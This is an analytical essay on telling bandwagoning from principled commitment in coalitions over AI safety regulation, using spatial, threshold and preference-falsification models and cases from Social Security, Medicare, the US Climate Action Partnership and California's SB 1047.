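# Bandwagoning and Principled Commitment in Coalitions over AI Safety Regulation

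## What bandwagoning and commitment mean, and how to tell them apart

Since about 2023, legislators in the United States and Europe have been writing rules to keep the most capable AI systems from causing severe harm. The measures range from rules that require a company to publish its safety plans to proposals that would require it to get a licence before releasing a model. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies disagree among themselves about the measures, as do legislators and national governments. Each measure has a coalition for it and another against it. A coalition here means the actors who support or oppose a measure together, formally or informally.

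Bandwagoning means supporting a side because it is likely to win, not because of what it proposes. Principled commitment means keeping a stated position whatever its chance of winning, even when doing so harms the supporter's own interests. The difference matters to anyone who has to count votes or decide how far to trust an ally, because bandwagoners leave when their side starts to look likely to lose. The two are hard to tell apart while a cause is doing well, because their endorsements look much alike. Even a change of side doesn't prove bandwagoning, since the bill may have changed or the likely alternative to it may have become worse.

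Most of the theory that helps here grew up around other subjects: alliances between states, primary elections, school budgets, riots and revolutions.

### From alliances to lobbies

Kenneth Waltz introduced the term "bandwagoning" to the study of international relations. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) contrasted bandwagoning, joining the stronger coalition, with "balancing", joining the weaker one. He credited the term to Stephen Van Evera, as Schweller recounts in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994). Waltz thought balancing was the normal case because smaller states have more to fear from the stronger side. Stephen Walt then based the distinction on threat instead of power. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he defined bandwagoning as alignment with "the source of danger", which makes it a kind of surrender, and concluded that states rarely do it.

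Schweller thought Walt had built this result into his method. Walt looked only at states under a serious external threat, which excluded states that joined the winner for gain. In ordinary speech, people join a bandwagon willingly because they expect to benefit. Schweller compared states to delegates at an American party convention, who want to back the nominee early because the nominee will later hand out jobs and favours. In his historical cases, "jackals" join a rising power to share the spoils, as Mussolini did in 1940. Other states join when the war is nearly over, and some join a movement because it looks like the future, as many poorer countries did with communism during the Cold War.

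Fear is still part of the explanation for bandwagoning. Carter (2022) found that weak states ally with aggressive neighbours when they face an external threat, especially if they are also in trouble at home.

Schweller's most useful point for legislation may be that balancing requires heavy sacrifice, while bandwagoning rarely requires any. His definition of bandwagoning is too broad to use unchanged, however. He held that compatible political goals matter more to alignment than power or threat, and the bandwagoning states he called jackals often wanted the same things as the state they followed. A senator who joins a growing coalition because it is about to pass what she has always asked for would be close to a bandwagoner in Schweller's sense. The definition above excludes her because she would support the same bill even if it were less likely to pass.

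Election researchers have asked a narrower question, whether people like to vote for winners as such. Callander's *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting* (2007) describes an equilibrium in which a bandwagon is certain to start when people vote one after another, driven partly by voters' beliefs about the candidates and partly by their wish to have picked the winner. *Sequential Voting with Externalities* (Alon, Babaioff and colleagues, 2012) also gives each voter a personal favourite. In its model, people vote publicly in turn, and a candidate wins on reaching a lead of M votes. Raising M does not bring more people's real preferences into the result. If B leads by M − 1 and the next voter prefers A, B is so close to winning that this voter does better to vote for B too, unless she cares very little about matching the winner. A lead of M − 1 therefore already decides the result, and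 the same reasoning applies to a lead of M − 2, and so on down. It stops at a small lead, whose size depends on how much voters value their favourite and how much they value matching the winner, but not on M. From that lead onwards, everybody votes for the leader.

Companies also endorse a bill publicly and one after another, so the result may apply to them, though not exactly, because companies, unlike the voters in the model, can wait or keep quiet.

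Experiments give some support to the idea that people like backing a winner for its own sake. *What motivates bandwagon voting behavior* (Morton and Ou, 2015) compared this desire with concern for other people and found support for a purely psychological motive. *Bandwagons in Costly Elections* describes similar evidence from Agranov and colleagues (2018). Several rival explanations failed to account for the bandwagons in their laboratory elections, which left the satisfaction of voting for the winner as the plausible one. *Bandwagons in Costly Elections* then reopens the case for one of those rivals, loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain. The motive is therefore fairly well attested among individual voters in experiments, but it is less clear whether companies or governments have anything like it. A company probably backs the winner for reasons more like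 those of Schweller's delegates, who expect favours.

Research on lobbying uses "bandwagon" in another sense. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) used 1996 disclosure reports to count the organisations lobbying the US federal government on 137 randomly sampled issues. The median issue drew 15 organisations. The busiest 5 per cent of issues accounted for more than 45 per cent of the lobbying, and the quieter half for less than 3 per cent. A "policy bandwagon" in the paper is an issue that attracts many lobbyists on both sides, which is different from joining the likely winner, but the proposed mechanism is relevant to both. Lobbyists spend much of their time watching one another, and a campaign that people regard as a lost cause has trouble recruiting partners, which makes it more likely to fail. The size of the stakes can't explain the whole pattern, because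 nominations to the US Supreme Court always concern the same office, yet the number of groups active on them ranged from 39 to 145.

The lopsided pattern holds outside Washington too. Hug and Jourdain report in *Explaining Policy Bandwagons with Markov Models* that the political scientist Darren Halpin found very few bandwagons among 1,691 consultations by the Scottish government. In *Who leads the band*, Berkhout and Hanegraaff attribute most of the similar unevenness at the European Commission to positive feedback, in which lobbying attracts more lobbying.

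### One firm on a line from 0 to 10

An actor that cares only about policy can change sides without bandwagoning. All possible rules for frontier developers can be placed on a line from 0, where there are no rules, to 10, where a company needs a licence before it releases a model. A duty to publish safety plans might be around 3 and compulsory outside testing around 7, though the exact positions don't affect the argument.

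Political scientists call this a spatial model. Each actor has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it could decide alone, and it prefers whichever available policy lies nearest to that point. It compares a bill with the fallback, the policy that results if the bill fails. The idea owes much to Romer and Rosenthal (1978), *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, which studies votes on public spending in which an official makes one proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. A voter in that model accepts the proposal if it is better than the fallback, even if some other policy would be better still. Voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each likes a policy less the further it lies from the ideal in either direction. The spatial model here also assumes, for simplicity, that policies equally far above and below an actor's ideal point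 are equally bad.

An actor therefore prefers the bill to the fallback if the actor's ideal point is on the bill's side of the midpoint between the two.

Suppose a firm has an ideal point of 3, meaning it would accept a modest set of rules. The bill is at 7, and the fallback is 0, or no rules at all. The firm opposes the bill because its ideal point is below the midpoint of 3.5, which puts it 3 steps from the fallback and 4 from the bill.

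Now the sponsors amend the bill to 5. The midpoint drops to 2.5, and the firm supports the bill, which is only 2 steps away. Most people would accept this as an honest change of position, the kind that amendments are meant to produce.

A firm can also come to support a bill because the fallback has changed, which is easier to miss. Suppose the bill stays at 7 but the fallback moves to 9, perhaps because a much stricter ballot measure looks sure to pass if the legislature does nothing. The midpoint is now 8, so the firm at 3 supports the unchanged bill that it was fighting a month earlier. Its preferences are the same, since it still wants 3 and 7 is nearer to 3 than 9 is, but an observer who looked only at the text would find the switch suspicious.

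Romer and Rosenthal made this point more generally for spending votes. If the spending that follows a "no" vote is already below what the median voter wants, lowering it further lets the official get a larger budget approved, because voters will accept more to avoid the fallback. Oregon later provided a rough test. Before 1987, its school districts asked voters for money with a fallback that was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending, unadjusted for inflation. *The twilight of the setter*, a study of those years, found that the safety net sharply limited officials' power to use the fallback as a threat.

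In Oregon the law fixed the fallback, but in AI policy the contending sides can move it. A strict state law raises it for a company that would like one federal standard. Preemption, a federal law or order that blocks state laws on the same matter, can lower it towards 0. Passage may also depend on a pivotal actor, one whose consent decides the outcome, such as the governor who vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. A single scale of strictness also leaves a lot out. Real bills differ in who enforces them, whom they cover and who can sue, and a company may care more about one of those than about strictness in general. When a company calls a bill too strict, it is worth checking whether it objected to the strictness or to one of these other features.

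### The wish to be on the winning side

The firm so far takes no interest in who wins, and in that it is probably unlike most firms. The formula below adds such an interest. It is an illustration only, with no data behind it, and its one purpose is to keep the different reasons for a switch apart. The firm supports the bill if

m × D + w × (2p − 1) − c > 0

D is the policy gain, the distance from the firm's ideal point to the fallback minus the distance from its ideal point to the bill. For the firm at 3 facing a bill at 7 and a fallback of 0, D is 3 − 4 = −1. The firm's support decides the outcome with probability m. The weight w is the value to the firm of ending up with the winners, whether for the pleasure of it or for a say when officials write the detailed rules. The bill passes with probability p, and c is what the firm loses by reversing a position it has already stated in public.

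A firm that supports the bill ends up on the winning side with probability p, and one that opposes it does so with probability 1 − p. The term 2p − 1 is the difference between these probabilities. It is negative when the bill is more likely to fail than pass, zero at even odds, and 1 when passage is certain.

Solving for p gives the odds at which the firm switches: one half, plus (c − m × D) divided by 2w. With m at 0.2 throughout, some values are:

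| Policy gain D | Weight on winning w | Cost of reversing c | The firm supports the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.1 | once p passes 0.65 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | once p passes 0.85 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.1 | never |
| +2 | 1 | 0.1 | once p passes 0.35 |
| +2 | 0 | 0.1 | at any p |

The rows with D = −1 describe a firm that dislikes the bill. If it cares about winning and has said little in public, it switches to supporting the bill when the chance of passage reaches about two in three. If it has testified against the bill and bought advertisements, reversing would be embarrassing, so it doesn't switch until the chance reaches 0.85. If it puts no weight on winning, it never switches. With c at 0.1, a firm with any w of 0.3 or less won't switch even when passage is certain.

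In the rows with D = +2, the fallback has moved to 9 and the firm prefers the bill on the merits. The firm that cares about winning still stays away while p is below 0.35. The desire to win leads actors to abandon things they favour as well as to join things they dislike, which is how people usually think of bandwagoning. It may partly explain Baumgartner and Leech's lost causes.

m and p are connected. When a bill is nearly sure to pass, one more supporter hardly matters, so m shrinks towards zero and the firm's opinion of the text has little effect on its decision. The decision then depends mainly on the weight on winning and the cost of reversing. With m at zero and c at 0.1, a firm that dislikes the bill and a firm that likes it switch at the same point, 0.55. Late endorsements of a sure winner are therefore very weak evidence of what the endorser thinks of the bill.

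### Tipping

Each actor's decision changes the odds the next one faces, so one switch can lead to others. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the classic account. A person's threshold is the number, or share, of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter took the idea from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation and illustrated it with a riot, but he meant it to apply to strikes, voting and the adoption of new technologies as well.

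In Granovetter's example, a hundred people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one rioter, because nobody else is willing to join just one person. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a troublemaker surrounded by solid citizens.

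He put the process into one equation. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). At each step, everyone whose threshold is at or below the current turnout joins if they haven't already. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

The switching odds in the table above are thresholds of this sort. Suppose that three firms dislike a bill equally and differ only in the cost of reversing, which is 0.1 for the first, 0.3 for the second and 0.5 for the third. Their switching points are then 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. When the odds of passage reach 0.66, the first firm endorses the bill, which raises the odds to 0.8. The second firm then endorses it, raising the odds to 0.9, and the third follows. Without the second firm, the odds stop at 0.8 and the third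 firm stays opposed, so it appears principled even though its dislike of the bill and its cost of reversing are the same in both cases.

Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does, and the same caution applies to roll calls. The US Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws in 2025 could have come from 99 convinced senators, or from a few convinced senators and many others who each joined once enough colleagues had.

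Real cascades are perhaps less brittle than the one in the riot example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group's make-up. In the riot, someone who joins on a whim might fill the gap left at threshold 1. *Threshold models of social influence* (2009) gives two reasons people have thresholds: they want to affiliate with a cause, and they judge its chance of success by how many have already joined.

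### What actors keep to themselves

The discussion so far takes stated positions at face value. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that revolutions so often surprise everyone because people hide what they want while the opposition looks weak. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran left the country, the CIA studied his regime and judged it very secure. As late as spring 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini was telling close associates that the Shah would survive.

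Kuran gives each person a private preference x between 0, the government's programme, and 1, the opposition's, and a public preference, which may be different. Declaring for a side brings two kinds of benefit. One is reputational and grows with the share of people who publicly support that side. The other is integrity, which shrinks the further the declaration lies from the person's private view. If S is the share expected to support the opposition, a person comes out for it when

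F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where F and f are the reputational rewards from the opposition and from the government, and N is the value of integrity. (This F has nothing to do with Granovetter's.) As S grows the left side rises and the right side falls, and people come over in the order of their private dislike of the regime. A small shock can therefore set off a large movement, because each new declaration makes the next one safer.

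The integrity term also explains who stays loyal when others desert. An earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock has no such term, so it predicts that everyone will desert as soon as they gain by it. But some of the Shah's supporters held on at great risk to themselves even after he had fallen. Kuran's explanation is that pretending otherwise was hardest for those who privately preferred the Shah most strongly. This is among the clearest accounts of principled commitment in this literature.

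Kuran's model closely resembles the support formula, with reputation in place of w and integrity partly in place of c. But c depends on what a firm has said in public, while integrity depends on what a person privately believes. A company that opposed a bill only because its trade association did might therefore be penalized for switching under the formula but not under Kuran's model. Kuran also leaves out the policy term, reasoning that one citizen's choice has a negligible effect on the outcome. That is fair for a citizen in a revolution, but much less so for one of the few frontier developers.

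### Four questions

The firm at 3 could come to endorse a bill it used to oppose for four different reasons, and the endorsement would look the same in each case. We can tell these reasons apart by identifying when the firm stated its earlier and later positions and asking what changed in between.

1. Did the text change? This means comparing the wording on the two dates, and above all the provisions that the actor had complained about. In the example, the bill moved from 7 to 5.
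2. Did the fallback change? Another state may have passed a law, a court may have struck one down, or a federal bill blocking state laws may have stalled. In the example, the fallback moved from 0 to 9.
3. Did the odds of passage change? Vote counts, a signal from a governor and a run of other endorsements all bear on p.
4. Did the evidence about risk change? A serious incident or a new test result can move the ideal point itself. If the firm at 3 comes to think that 4 is right, it lies beyond the midpoint of 3.5 and supports the original bill at 7 against a fallback of 0.

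If only a bill's odds of passing changed before an actor switched sides, bandwagoning is the leading explanation. If another factor changed, such as the bill's text, and the change fits the actor's earlier complaints, it can explain the switch without bandwagoning. An amendment that made a bill stricter, for example, would not explain why a company that had opposed the bill as too strict now supports it.

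In practice the answers are seldom so clear, because several things often change at once. Sponsors amend bills to win votes, so a bill's text and its odds of passing tend to change in the same week. For the firm with w = 1 and c = 0.1, suppose the bill moves from 7 to 5 while its chance of passing rises from 0.4 to 0.6. With the amendment alone, the sum is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1, and the firm stays opposed. With the better odds alone, it is −0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1, which is −0.1 again. With both, it is +0.3, and the firm endorses the bill. Because the firm needed both changes, there is no good answer to whether it moved on principle or for advantage.

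A change in a bill's odds can also come with information about its merits, since legislators who know little about AI may follow colleagues who know more and treat a run of endorsements as evidence about the bill as well as its prospects. Economists have modelled this kind of herding since the early 1990s, and the actors in those models don't care about being on the winning side. Kuran's hidden preferences raise a different problem, because an actor that privately agreed with a bill all along may speak up only when the bill looks viable. Its public position then moves closer to its convictions, even though only the bill's odds have changed. Earlier statements or leaked drafts may reveal the private agreement, but often there will be no such evidence.

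Actors that keep their position need to be judged as carefully as actors that change it. Holding a position shows commitment only when the actor gives something up by holding it. A company that opposes a bill with a one-in-five chance of passing is already on the likely winning side, so its steadiness is not evidence of commitment. The same is true of a government that stands by a declaration without penalties, such as those from the AI summits between Bletchley in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026. The useful evidence comes from actors that keep their position after the odds have turned against them, or while a customer or party leader is pressing them to change.

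Even then, the reason may not be principle. Suppose the earlier firm with no interest in winning has a cost of reversing of 0.5, and the bill is amended to 5. The firm now prefers the bill to the fallback, with D at +1, but 0.2 × 1 − 0.5 is still below zero. It keeps opposing a bill it would rather see pass because it has said too much against it to reverse its position.

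## What climate and health-care laws showed about firms that change sides

American business groups have left extensive records on laws they first opposed and later supported. For two of these laws, Social Security in 1935 and Medicare in 1965, researchers can compare what the groups told Congress with what they told each other, but still disagree about whether the support was genuine.

### Endorsing what will pass anyway

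The Social Security Act created federal old-age insurance, funded by a payroll tax, and more or less obliged the states to insure workers against unemployment. Some well-known executives backed it, and several scholars have concluded that business wanted the Act and helped to shape it. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) found that many of these executives supported it only because they feared something worse. They call this strategic accommodation, in which an actor endorses a measure it would rather not have because some law looks unavoidable and an endorsement may help to get a milder one.

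Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, who sat on the government's advisory council, estimated that only about 5 per cent of employers favoured anything like Social Security. In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), privately told a group of prominent employers that businessmen advising the government were inclined "to support something which they themselves don't believe in", and asked them not to repeat it. Lund thought business should say openly what it believed, whatever its chances of success.

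Employers who accommodated the Social Security bill got little in return. They made three visible attempts to change it, seeking a different way of funding unemployment insurance, contributions from employees, and an exemption for companies that already had pension plans. All three failed, though the Senate accepted the exemption before giving way to President Roosevelt and the House. Edwin Witte, the Act's chief architect, won over wavering senators by warning them that the alternative would be worse, and avoided praising the bill.

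The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Wisconsin. Most business representatives there opposed the state's unemployment insurance law, the first in the country. After it passed, neighbouring states began to consider costlier plans, and Wisconsin employers became enthusiastic about their own state's law.

Support that comes after a law has passed is even harder to interpret. In a 1939 *Fortune* survey, only 17.3 per cent of executives wanted to repeal Social Security. By then a company might have changed its mind, adjusted its pension plan to fit the law or given up. Hacker and Pierson warn against treating such support as evidence of what businesses wanted when the law passed in 1935.

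### The Medicare dispute

The NAM and the US Chamber of Commerce spent the early 1960s fighting federal health insurance for the elderly. Then the Democrats won a landslide in November 1964, which brought 69 new Democrats into the House. Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, compared what the same people said before and after the election, using the two groups' archives, President Johnson's recorded telephone calls and the minutes of closed committee sessions.

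In January 1964 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's witness, Karl Schlotterbeck, told Congress that the country did not need "social security medicine". In May 1965 he agreed that some retired people had trouble paying for hospital care, but asked for higher cash benefits instead. After its staff noted that only two members of the House committee handling the bill could still be relied on to vote against Medicare, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) began urging its members to back a voluntary insurance plan from John Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican. A NAM poll in January 1965 found its members almost unanimously opposed to Medicare in any form.

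The spatial model from the previous section describes the NAM's move well. Suppose no programme is at 0, Byrnes's plan at 4 and the administration's bill at 6, and the NAM wants 0. It opposes Byrnes's plan as long as the fallback is 0. After the election the fallback is 6, so it prefers Byrnes's plan to the likely alternative. The election raised the odds of the administration's bill and thereby changed the fallback for Byrnes's plan. The questions about odds and fallback therefore have to be asked separately for each bill. A bandwagoner would have endorsed the administration's bill, the likely winner, but the NAM endorsed Byrnes's plan.

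The tactic backfired. The American Medical Association had spent more than $900,000 advertising that the administration's plan covered too little. In March 1965 Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman, unexpectedly combined that plan's hospital insurance with Byrnes's cover for doctors' bills and a state programme for the poor that the association had proposed as an alternative. The association and Byrnes now faced a larger bill, built partly from their own proposals.

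Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, rejects this reading. He argues that business was deeply divided over Medicare, that many large corporations sincerely supported it, and that Broockman drew conclusions about business from the official positions of two lobbies. The NAM, he adds, had a far-right streak that many executives disliked. The two also dispute a letter of February 1965 in which M. E. Feary, who supervised the NAM's employee benefits, told Byrnes that industry could strongly support several features of his plan. Swenson once cited the letter as a sign that business interests had shifted. Broockman points out that Feary listed only the plan's advantages over the administration's bill, not reasons to prefer it to having no law. Swenson replies that Feary wasn't speaking for the NAM, and that Broockman gives the lobbies no motive for pretending, because nothing worse than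 Medicare was under consideration.

The objection about motive seems weak, at least for the Byrnes plan, because the worse alternative was the administration's bill itself. The objection about lobbies is stronger. Broockman concedes that the NAM and the Chamber may not have represented all businesses, and a carmaker already paying for its retirees' health care had good reason to want the government to take over some of the cost. In *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, Broockman restated his remedy, which is to follow how an actor's stated position changes as its strategic situation changes. That method works for single companies as well as for lobbies, and it is similar to the approach of the four questions.

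### Three companies leave the climate partnership

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) brought large companies and environmental groups together to ask Congress to limit greenhouse gas emissions through cap and trade, in which the government caps total emissions and companies buy and sell permits within the cap. USCAP started in early 2007, just after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Until then, large American companies had mostly promoted voluntary commitments, and *Corporate Policy Preferences in the EU and the US* reports that many observers saw the launch as a major shift.

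Henry Waxman and Ed Markey used USCAP's blueprint as a foundation for the climate bill that the House passed in 2009, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). The bill stalled in the Senate, and in January 2010 a special election in Massachusetts cost the Democrats the sixtieth vote they needed to end a filibuster. On 16 February, BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar announced that they would not renew their USCAP memberships.

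All three companies that left the US climate coalition told AFP that they still backed efforts for a green economy but thought the proposed laws were unfair to them (*Companies leave US climate coalition*, 2010). A BP spokesman complained that concessions made to the coal industry to win votes would hold down demand for natural gas for ten to fifteen years. ConocoPhillips (2010) wanted fairer treatment of transport and a bigger role for gas.

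These complaints were probably sincere, but they don't explain very well why the companies left when they did. The companies had stayed in USCAP after the House passed its bill, concessions included, the year before. The clearest change between that vote and their departure was that a law had become less likely. A seat in USCAP gave an oil company some say over the terms of any law that passed, so the seat became less useful after that, while the complaints remained. Inside Climate News suggested that USCAP might now take stronger positions, which would make sense if the departing members had been holding it back.

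There are other possible explanations. The companies let their memberships lapse instead of resigning, so the renewal date may have set the timing. Natural gas had also become more abundant, which gave oil and gas producers a new interest to defend. Shell was the only oil company to stay, although it faced the same odds in the Senate. In *Fighting the Future*, Finnegan and Meckling (2026) found that the American companies most exposed to short-term investors oppose climate policy more, because its costs come now and its gains later. The timing doesn't show whether Shell stayed because of conviction or calculation.

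Mufson (2010) reported in the *Washington Post* article *ConocoPhillips, BP and Caterpillar Quit USCAP* that losing the three companies further reduced the bill's chances. This is Granovetter's tipping process in reverse, though it did not go far, since 28 members remained.

### Opposing, hedging and gaining from a rule

Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, explains a company's strategy by whether a rule would help or hurt the company and how much pressure for regulation it perceives. The possible strategies are opposition, hedging, support and non-participation. Presumably, a company the rule would hurt opposes it when pressure is low and hedges when pressure is high, taking part to limit the damage. A company that would gain presumably stays out when pressure is low and supports the rule once it has a chance of passing. Meckling tested the account on the making of the European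 Union's emissions trading scheme and found hedging increasingly common.

On this account, the oil companies in USCAP were hedging, and they stopped when the pressure fell. The account also implies that a company could change its public position twice in three years while its goals stayed the same.

A company's position on a policy can also depend on other companies. *Breaking Ranks* proposes that a business coalition opposes a rule together when the rule would hurt most members, few of them think it is inevitable, and their peers press them to keep opposing it. Some members then oppose the policy mainly because of their relations with the others, which the paper calls "strategic opposition". In Kuran's account, citizens hid their dislike of a regime for similar reasons.

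Some companies want a rule even though it raises their costs. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, explains this with a model of two firms that sell the same product. The more the two produce between them, the lower the price, and a rule adds a cost to every unit each firm makes. If the firms are otherwise alike, a firm's profit works out as

(a − 2 × own cost + rival's cost)² ÷ 9

where a measures the size of the market. The firm's own cost counts against it twice and its rival's counts once in its favour, because a rival with higher costs produces less and leaves more of the market. A firm therefore gains from the rule if compliance costs its rival more than twice as much per unit.

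When a is 12 and there is no rule, each firm earns 16. If a rule costs one firm 1 per unit and the other 3, the first firm's profit rises to about 18.8 and the second's drops to about 5.4. If the rule costs the second firm only 1.5 per unit, the first firm's profit falls from 16 to about 14.7, so it would oppose the rule despite having the lower cost.

The economist Bruce Yandle calls coalitions that include such firms "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers liked the bans because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The bootlegger wants the law, so he is neither bandwagoning nor accommodating anyone. He can be expected to keep supporting it when its chances fall, but to lose interest if an amendment removes the part that hurts his rivals.

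Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, argues that a company may back cap and trade only because it prefers it to a stricter rule. Scholars had assumed that companies backing cap and trade preferred it to the status quo. Kennard's formula compares a rule with no rule, so it explains a company's support only where the company would want the rule even without the threat of a stricter one.

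### What to expect of AI companies

If AI companies behave as the accommodating employers and the oil companies did, they will endorse a safety bill only once some law looks likely. They will endorse the mildest version available or ask for changes that weaken it, and they will drop their support when a law becomes less likely. A company that endorsed a bill early, asked for nothing weaker and kept supporting it as the bill's chances fell would be hard to explain this way. It might still be a bootlegger, backing the bill because it hurts competitors, so one would need to check how much the bill would cost its rivals.

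Late support can have an innocent explanation, because companies pay attention to very few issues at a time. Baumgartner and Leech analysed more than 19,000 lobbying reports and found them concentrated on a few issues, eight of which drew more than 300 groups each. *Drawing Lobbyists* also concludes that in most cases officials have to act on an issue before groups mobilise around it. A company that says nothing until a bill is in committee may not have had a view before then.

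Public opposition can also be misleading. Broockman notes that actors sometimes overstate their opposition to a bill they would accept, to win another concession, as liberal Democrats did when they threatened to vote against the Affordable Care Act of 2010 unless it included a public insurance option.

The comparison with AI is weak in several places. Employers in 1935 knew roughly what a payroll tax would cost them, and the oil companies knew how carbon permits would affect refining. The evidence about AI risk is much less settled, so the policy an AI company prefers may really change in a year or two. Some AI executives also warned of catastrophic risks and asked for regulation in 2023, before American legislators had a serious bill for them to oppose. Their later positions can be compared with these earlier ones, as Broockman recommends, but the executives risked little by asking for regulation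 in general when no particular rule was on offer.

Hacker and Pierson argue that before the 1930s the states passed little social legislation because they feared that employers would move elsewhere, and that business lost much of this power when the decisions shifted to Washington. A frontier AI developer gains less by moving, since a large state can regulate companies that do business there wherever they have their offices. AI companies therefore have a reason to want a federal law that preempts state laws, and most employers in 1935 did not have this reason.

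The number of firms also matters. USCAP lost three companies and carried on with 28 members, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. One of them can get a bill rewritten in return for its support, and that support can then improve the bill's chances of passing. The company may therefore have caused the very changes in the bill's text and chances that seem to explain why it switched sides.

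## California's vetoed bill of 2024, SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. The bill proposed specific rules for AI companies, and frontier developers disagreed over it. It passed both houses of the California Legislature by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

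### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol (a plan for testing the model and managing its dangers) and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The official digest, reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, also lists a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2026, a statement of compliance to the state attorney general, reports of safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Developers could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Cloud companies would have had to check whether customers renting very large amounts of computing power meant to train such a model.

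The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers that broke these rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations.

Legislators amended the text ten times, five times in each house, and not always to soften it. In June they dropped an exemption for developers who could show in advance that a model would not be dangerous, and added the outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The biggest concessions came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11–3 with amendments from Wiener. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backed the bill, describes each one.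 The table compares these amendments with the requests that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had sent to the committee on 23 July.

| Text in July | Text after 15 August | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| A new state office, the Frontier Model Division | No Division; an existing agency takes over its main duties | No Division |
| Civil penalties even where a violation does no harm | Penalties only for harm or imminent risk | Penalties before any harm only for missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risk |
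| "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the safety plan | Quality of the plan as a factor in judging care |
| Penalty of perjury for false certificates | No such penalty | No such penalty |
| Uniform prices for models and computing power | No pricing rule | No pricing rule |
| Shutdown and deletion of a model named as court remedies | Neither named | Secure storage in place of deletion |
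| Specific tests described before training | Tests recorded before release | Less precision about tests |
| Safety plans filed with the Division | Redacted plans published and sent to the attorney general | Redacted plans published |
| Contractors run their own whistleblowing schemes | The developer's scheme is enough | No duties for contractors |
| Cloud companies check large customers | No change | No such duty |
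| Incident reports within 72 hours | No change | 15 days |

The amendments also tightened one provision by having the state issue binding rules for auditors, where the Division would only have offered guidance. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) includes the customer checks among the provisions removed, but they remained in the final bill, and Anthropic was still complaining about them in late August.

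### The positions, from the letters

Anthropic labeled its July letter "support if amended", a category that lets a group tell California legislators which changes would win its backing. Anthropic (2024) wanted the state to require safety plans without prescribing or enforcing their contents. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic promised to support the bill if the committee made all the changes it requested, said it might or might not if the committee made only some, and would not support the bill as written.

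On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the bill but did not ask him to sign it. By then Anthropic (2024) considered the bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and believed that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and worried that the audit rules might allow the prescriptive enforcement that Anthropic had objected to in July.

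OpenAI sent Wiener a letter the same day under the heading "OPPOSE". Chun and colleagues mistakenly list the company among the bill's supporters. In the letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the most serious risks concern national security, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

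In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a federal agency license the most capable models, which is 10 on the scale used here. Opposing a state bill does not contradict a request for federal licensing, and Kwon did list federal bills that OpenAI supported. But as he described them, those bills would back the US AI Safety Institute, share research computing and fund AI education, without imposing any duty on frontier developers. In August 2024 the realistic alternative to SB 1047 was therefore close to 0. A company that really wanted 10 should prefer a bill at 5 to no rules, unless it cared more about who enforced the rules than about how strict they were. OpenAI may have felt that way. The 2023 request may also have involved little commitment, like other executives' calls for regulation that year.

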